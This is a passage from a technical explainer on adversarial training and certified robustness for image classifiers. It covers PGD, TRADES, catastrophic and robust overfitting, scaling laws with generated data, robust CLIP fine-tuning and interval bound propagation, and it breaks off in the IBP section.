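Step 2 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alterations are worst. By Danskin's theorem, this is harmless if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same, so one run per image seems to be enough for training.

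"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), using seven steps of 2/255 and limiting the total change to each pixel value to 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Some small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

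The attack makes adversarial training slow. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each epoch, or pass through the training data. Adversarial training with an $N$-step attack computes $N$ gradients for the attack and one more for the update, so a ten-step attack makes an epoch take about eleven times as much computation. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings on CIFAR-10 for three methods. An epoch took 13 seconds when one gradient computation served both the attack and the update, 25 seconds with a separate one-step attack, and 105 seconds with seven PGD steps, close to the expected ratio of 1:2:8.

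### TRADES

The min-max objective gives a developer no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the image wrong even without an attack, or it may get the clean image right but change its answer after an allowed change. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

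$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \text{CE}\left(f(x), y\right) + \beta \, \text{KL}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives for the clean image, $f(x')$ is the list for the attacked image, and CE is the cross-entropy. The KL divergence measures how far apart two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ are:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

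The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. In the original method, the attack also maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It has to start from a slightly altered image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero.

Suppose there are two classes and two candidate models, with these made-up probabilities for the correct class of one image:

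| Model | Clean image | Attacked image | CE | KL | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.698 | 0.12 | 4.24 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Model A classifies the clean image more confidently than model B, but only model B is still right under attack. Model A has the lower loss at β = 0.1, and model B has the lower loss at β = 6. The two losses are equal at a β of about 0.35.

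The KL term does not depend on the label, so a network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same answer. A very large β pushes training toward that solution.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β to 5 added only another 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack. Much of that lead later turned out to depend on when training stopped.

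### Catastrophic overfitting

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use FGSM, which takes only one step. For years this didn't seem to work. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation limits, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues showed that whether FGSM training works depends on small details of the attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under 50-step PGD in the last column.

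| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps of PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The network is reasonably robust for a while, and then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. The usual training curves don't show the collapse, because the training loss keeps falling and accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

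Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights many times per epoch. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, around the twentieth, and most of the drop happened within about 75 batches. Between two saved copies 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

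The network has learned to resist only the kind of changes it sees in training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network had trained against steps of 8/255 and still did well at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. One large step passes over the weak region close to the image, while PGD's small steps land in it. This is gradient masking caused by the training itself rather than by an added defence.

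Ordinary optimisation doesn't repair the damage, because the damage barely changes the training loss. When Pan interpolated linearly from a robust set of weights to a collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness.

### Early remedies for the collapse

The random start in the table, which looked like a solution in 2020, mostly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. It also helps less when the attacker may make larger changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, at a limit of 16/255, single-step training with a random start reaches 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for training with ten-step PGD.

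The two 2020 papers explain the benefit of a random start differently. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the network to more varied changes. Without it, FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly the full limit, so the network never trains on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* instead attributes the benefit to the total change being smaller on average after a random start and clipping, which makes the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate. That account also explains why a step of 16/255 brings the collapse back.

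Early stopping is a safeguard that takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped when accuracy suddenly fell. With this check, the first run in the table finished with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended too soon. The check also needs a strong enough attack. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was still 86% after the collapse.

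Another option is to switch to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins, so that the network can recover. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained this way stayed robust without a random start, although it collapsed and recovered several times. Single-step training with a random start but no switch to PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

General-purpose limits on the weights are less dependable. According to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), penalizing large weights did not stop the model from losing robustness late in training, and clipping the weights helped only partly, because the model could still lose robustness again at any point.

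### Fast adversarial training in 2026

Newer single-step methods can match multi-step training on the standard benchmark. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each on CIFAR-10 with the same network, schedule and data, using three random seeds. The table shows a selection. N-FGSM uses a wider random start, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

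| Method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores 37.3% here rather than zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping when a run collapses. Averages can also hide how unreliable a method is. FGSM with a random start varied by 5.3 points between seeds, and another method, ELLE, varied by 25.

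Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to adjust the attack before a collapse. It compares the gradients at the start and end of the attack step. If the loss is nearly linear between those points, the gradients are similar and a large step is safe. When the gradients differ, a large step may jump over the weak region. Single-step training already produces both gradients, so comparing them adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, a comparable measure of gradient similarity began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

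SORA turns the agreement into a maximum step size:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{\text{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients before and after the step, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. SORA uses a running average of $v$ over past batches, and sets the maximum step to $\alpha_{\max}$ if $v$ reaches 1. In the published settings, $\alpha_0$ is 0.02 and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 16/255, or about 0.063. When $v$ is 0.9, the formula gives 0.2, so the maximum step is capped at $\alpha_{\max}$. When $v$ is 0.5, the maximum step is 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then draws a separate step between zero and this maximum for every pixel value, so that the network can't specialise in one size of change.

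On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost all the time, which suggests that this dataset isn't very hard for single-step training. The advantage is clearer on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where SORA had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap was only 3 points (18.6% and 15.5%), although SORA was also 8 points more accurate on clean images. The older methods used the best settings from earlier papers, which favours SORA because it was designed to need no tuning. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

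Pan takes a different approach and repairs the weights. During training, the program also keeps a running average of them:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

The average of the weights changes so slowly that new weights replace less than 4% of it over the 75 batches of a typical collapse. In the run with plain FGSM, the averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the current network collapsed. Pan's method therefore resets the weights to the average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount.

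Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as PGD with weight averaging. However, resetting depends on the rest of Pan's procedure, including a loss that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, somewhat like TRADES and NuAT. Resetting fails with plain FGSM. Pan's explanation is that the weights then drift steadily in one direction and eventually shift the average too.

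### Robust overfitting

Training against a strong attack avoids the sudden collapse, but the network can still lose robustness gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

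It is surprising because large networks usually tolerate long training well. Even in this experiment, clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, as robust accuracy fell. The same decline appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Pixel limit | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
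| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its robust accuracy fluctuated by about 9 points in the last epochs.

A developer can tell the two failures apart by running PGD on both training and test images:

| Curve | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
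|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy, training images | Falls to about zero | Keeps rising |
| PGD accuracy, test images | Falls to about zero | Usually falls by several points |
| Clean test accuracy | Often rises | Usually changes little |
| Speed | An epoch or two | Many epochs |

When Rice and colleagues used a smaller attack step, their single-step training never collapsed, but its robust accuracy still fell gradually from 46.3% to 40.2%.

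The cause remains unsettled. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two main possible causes from the literature: the network memorises training images that it can't classify robustly, and training ends in a sharp region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Network size doesn't seem to be the problem. In Rice and colleagues' tests, wider networks were more robust but still lost robustness in the same way. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't help either, since it smoothed the robustness curve but lowered its peak.

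### Stopping, averaging and perturbing the weights

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from its best epoch. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and chose the network that did best. They compared this with common ways to reduce overfitting, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
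|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

The peaks in the last column were selected on the test set, except for early stopping, whose network was selected on held-out images instead. This made its result only 0.2 points worse.

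Early stopping also changed the comparison between methods. The published TRADES result, 56.6% robust accuracy, came from a network near its peak. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its own peak, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack as the published result. Most of the apparent gain from TRADES's new loss therefore came from a shorter training schedule.

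TRADES may still have an advantage when pretrained networks are fine-tuned on little data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared it with plain adversarial training in this setting, across 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, loss, fine-tuning method and dataset, tuning the hyperparameters for each. TRADES did better overall, especially with large networks, but had no clear advantage with attention-based ones. This doesn't contradict Rice and colleagues' finding, which was about training from scratch.

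Choosing the best epoch on held-out images is now routine, and the FastAT benchmark does it for every method. Weight averaging is a common addition, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes both as partial remedies. In Pan and Yao's results, PGD training with averaging scores 6 points higher under AutoAttack than PGD training without it, but loses 3 points of clean accuracy. It takes almost no extra time. The size of the effect is uncertain because Pan and Yao also write that they applied weight averaging to every method, so it is unclear how the two entries differ.

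Adversarial weight perturbation targets the sharp regions. After attacking the images, the program also moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies the update to the original weights. Training then favours weights that can change slightly without making the model less resistant to attack. The method adds at least one more gradient computation per batch, which is a small increase when the attack takes ten steps but a large one for single-step training.

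Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tested, only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images and added these to the adversarial training set. Robust accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, but the best network reached 59.8%, more than 6 points above early stopping alone.

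## How far do more data, compute and pretraining take adversarial training?

Rice and colleagues got their most robust CIFAR-10 network by adding 500,000 images to the original 50,000. Developers now add tens or hundreds of millions, nearly all of them from image generators. These extra images, larger networks and longer training have raised the best robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit from about 55% to about 75%.

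### Training images from a generator

The usual generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. Developers train it on the same 50,000 images as the classifier and generate pictures one class at a time, so every picture has a label. The generated pictures help a great deal, even though they add no real photographs to the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results for WideResNets, which are ResNets with wider layers. The two numbers in each name give the depth and width.

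| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The images account for only part of the improvement, because the last network is also much larger than the others, and training on 20 million images lasted six times as long as training on one million.

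### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, with TRADES and a ten-step attack. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million generated images. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so the fit shows the benefit of adding new images.

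They also varied how realistic the images were. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Three generators, run with different numbers of steps, gave seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65.

With $N$ weights and $D$ training images, their main formula is equivalent to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\kappa}$$

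The first term, with $\alpha=0.24$ and $A=6.69$, shrinks as the network grows. The second, with $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $B=9.89$, shrinks as the dataset grows. The third, with $\kappa=0.16$ and $E=0.48$, remains however large both become, and it is higher for less realistic images. $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images. To turn it into accuracy under 40-step PGD, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

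$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, roughly nine times as many as ordinary training. This is a little less than you would expect from counting gradients, because the attack steps don't compute gradients for the weights.

Putting numbers into the formula shows how slowly robustness grows. These predictions are for the most realistic images in the study, with an FID of 1.65:

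| Weights | Images | Operations | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 69.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 8 × 10²¹ | 75.4% |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 78.9% |
| No limit | No limit | – | 83.7% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute closes about 40% of the remaining distance to the limit. The first adds six points, and the second adds less than four.

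### Spending the compute well

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, a developer with more compute should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. But for the least realistic images, a simpler fit implies that most of the extra compute should go into the network, because adding bad data helps little.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.6%.

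Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-94-16, with 366 million weights, on real images mixed with 500 million generated ones, some of them repeats. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, a record at the time. For a run of this size, the formula predicts about 73.6% under PGD, where accuracy is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack. The prediction was therefore close, even though the run used more images than any in the main fit. Another network, trained only on generated images and shown each one once, still reached 71.7%.

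### The predicted ceiling

The 83.7% limit in the table comes from imperfect images. With an FID of zero, the third term of the formula falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to about 90%. This estimate is uncertain because a second formula in the same study, which describes poor images better, gives 0.52 for this term, and the same conversion then gives a limit of 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is about 700 million times the compute of their best network, so the estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond anything they tested. It also assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same. The estimate is therefore better evidence that scaling this method is a poor plan than that robustness will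 require that much compute. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already found that larger models didn't bring proportionate gains.

The returns may be better for language models that classify text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained such models and measured the compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. The compute needed grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), more slowly than pretraining compute, so it fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

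### Images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling below 100% could come from a fault in the formula, or some attacked images might be impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled the attacked versions.

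The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Some attacked images clearly no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. One attacked horse, for example, looks like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

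The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it seems. The labellers did about 25 points better on the original images than on the attacked ones, but they still mislabelled more than one in ten of the originals. So part of their error comes from small, blurry images that were hard to label even before the attack. Three labellers from the research team are also a very small sample.

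Still, the study shows that changing each pixel by at most 8/255 sometimes changes the class of an image, which the threat model is supposed to rule out. This problem grows as networks become more robust. Earlier experiments found that attacks on ordinary networks fool people only when they have little time to look, whereas attacks on robust networks can fool people who have plenty of time.

### The record in 2026, and its cost

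The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. It has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, plus MeanSparse, a modification applied after training. On ImageNet, the best model has 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. The newest model on the whole leaderboard dates from 2024.

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would be on clean images. Bunzel added that comparison for all 186 models. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

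| Dataset and limit | Models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

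The gap depends so much on the reference model because ordinary models differ widely in accuracy too. On ImageNet, the best has 91.0% clean accuracy and the median has 82.6%. Some of the leading models have newer architectures or were pretrained on huge photo collections, so comparing a robust model with them measures more than the effect of adversarial training. But for a company choosing a product, the best ordinary model may be the right comparison, since the company could use that model instead.

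Comparing each model with a normally trained network of the same architecture gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the training procedure, but for about half the models no such result had been published. Bunzel used a similar network instead, and the CIFAR-100 comparisons seem to contain an error. The gap reported for the top CIFAR-100 model, 20.21 points, implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and far above the 80.75% typical of matched networks on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 14 points for exact matches is therefore more trustworthy, although it covers only ten models.

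Even exactly matched models may differ in data or training time. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a better-controlled comparison, because the same team trained three sizes of one network on ImageNet both with and without attacks. Clean accuracy was 80.4% to 82.7% with ordinary training and about 10 points lower with adversarial training.

The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has been shrinking. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 87.0% to 91.4%.

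### Learning from a diffusion model's internal activations

A diffusion model can also help with training in a more direct way. To remove noise from a picture, it has to compute useful features of what the picture shows. Huang and colleagues used these features as an extra target for the classifier:

1. They add a little noise to a clean training image, run it through a frozen diffusion model, and record the activations in a middle layer.
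2. They attack the image as usual and record the classifier's own activations on the attacked version.
3. A small extra network translates the classifier's activations into the diffusion model's format, and the loss rewards similarity between the two.

The user discards the diffusion model and the extra network after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues tested the method with and without 4 million generated images, starting from a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network:

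| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9% | 49.4% |
| With diffusion features | 74.5% | 51.8% |
| With generated images | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| With both | 76.3% | 56.4% |

The features and the generated images each help, and using both gives nearly the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-10, the features matter less when there are many generated images. With 50 million of them, adding the features raised the accuracy of a vision transformer (a network built on attention layers) from 71.3% to 72.0% under AutoAttack and from 94.4% to 95.1% on clean images. The resulting model is less robust than the record holder, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher.

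Training on noisy images can't explain the gain by itself. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% the classifier reached without any extra target.

Huang and colleagues cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this may explain why they help. Most earlier work credits their realism instead, and Bartoldson and colleagues' formula includes FID, a measure of realism. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a network trained with generated images needed only 11 independent directions in its last layer to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. This is a small difference between two networks, and they leave the explanation open.

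### Starting from a pretrained network

Few developers have millions of images for their own task, real or generated, but they can take a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it adversarially on a small one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, including pets, flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures. Fine-tuning used only attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255. The tests covered clean images, common corruptions and attacks under three measures of size, and produced 7,200 results.

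The best combination was a ConvNeXt that had ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and was then trained with the TRADES loss. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and test conditions. Convolutional networks came first on every dataset, despite the popularity of attention-based networks. Among the smallest networks, hybrids of the two types did best.

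The value of adversarial pretraining depended on how much fine-tuning followed. With only five epochs of fine-tuning, or when only the last layer was trained, adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of these networks came ninth. A developer with little compute is better off starting from an adversarially pretrained network, but a developer with more may not need to. Fifty epochs are worth the extra compute, since the best total score was 61% higher than with five.

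This ranking doesn't settle whether adversarial pretraining is worthwhile in general. Only five of the 40 networks had it, and all five were pretrained on the standard ImageNet, while the top-ranked network was pretrained on the larger version. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of attacks during pretraining with the effect of more data. The study also tested only small datasets and networks of up to 90 million weights, so the advantage it found for convolutional networks may not hold at larger scales.

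### Making CLIP robust

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from images and captions on the web to represent pictures and text in a common format. It can classify an image without further training by finding the class description whose representation is most similar to the image's. Its pretraining gives it no protection against a determined attacker. In *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025), a CLIP model had 59.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255.

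Larger models and datasets do help against milder changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on noise, masks drawn over the picture, changes of style and similar alterations. The share of correct answers that these alterations turned wrong was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times more weights. None of the alterations used the model's gradients, so the result is little evidence of how the models would fare against a white-box attacker.

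Robustness to such an attacker again takes adversarial training. A method called FARE fine-tunes the part of CLIP that processes images, and needs no labels. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's representation of the clean image and $\phi_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the new model's representation of the attacked one. Because the target is CLIP's own output, the model can still match pictures with text.

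FARE can lower clean accuracy sharply early in fine-tuning, and the accuracy does not fully recover. Khodabandeh and colleagues therefore added a limit on how far the representation of a clean image may move. Their method, LORE, raises the penalty for images that exceed the limit and lowers it for the rest. The table gives average accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method used for fine-tuning, after both trained against changes of up to 4/255.

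| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| LORE | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

LORE does better than FARE in every column but loses 14 points of clean accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might lower the robust scores.

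## Can training produce a guarantee?

A thorough attack can still miss an error. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points on an image, and a small digit classifier still labeled it an 8. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change to the image that made the classifier label it a 2.

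A certificate is a proof that no change allowed by the threat model alters the model's answer for a given image, so no later attack within that threat model can overturn it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because a proof can fail for an image that is robust, and an attack can miss a change that would fool the model.

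### Why proofs usually fail

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof that a network is robust. Most networks use a function, ReLU, that replaces negative values with zero. If the allowed changes can push a neuron's value to either side of zero, an exact verifier may have to check both cases, and 50 such neurons give up to about 10¹⁵ combinations. Faster verifiers overestimate the range of possible outputs, so they fail to certify some images on which the network is robust.

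Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD. It kept 42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and a network with 25% certified accuracy would fail on all ten about 6% of the time. But the same architecture reached 35.8% certified accuracy when they trained it for certification.

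Sometimes the training has to match the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) compares two digit classifiers with the same architecture. One verifier certified 88% of images for the network trained with the kind of bound the verifier uses, and 42% for the network trained with another kind.

*Veriphi* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, certifying 58–94% of images for adversarially trained networks and 1% for networks trained for certification. A very small perturbation limit could explain the high figures but not the 1%, because it would make certification easier for both kinds of network. The 1% more likely reflects poor training, since several other teams get about 35% at a limit of 8/255.

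### Interval bound propagation

The most common form of certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with a box that contains every allowed version of the image and computes a box that contains every possible output of each layer in turn. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of the box become

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

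where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, IBP replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. In a layer of two neurons, the first computes the sum of the pixels and the second computes their difference. The margin, the correct class's score minus the wrong class's, is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.5.

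| Quantity | Original image | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Pixel $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Margin $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The true margin is always positive, so the image is robust, but IBP can't prove it. Its lower bound combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.4$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.6$. IBP doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same pixel. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer.

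To use the bound in training, Gowal and colleagues give the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They then add the cross-entropy of these worst-case scores $\hat{z}$ to the usual loss on the ordinary scores $z$:

$$L = \kappa\, \text{CE}(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \text{CE}(\hat{z}, y)$$

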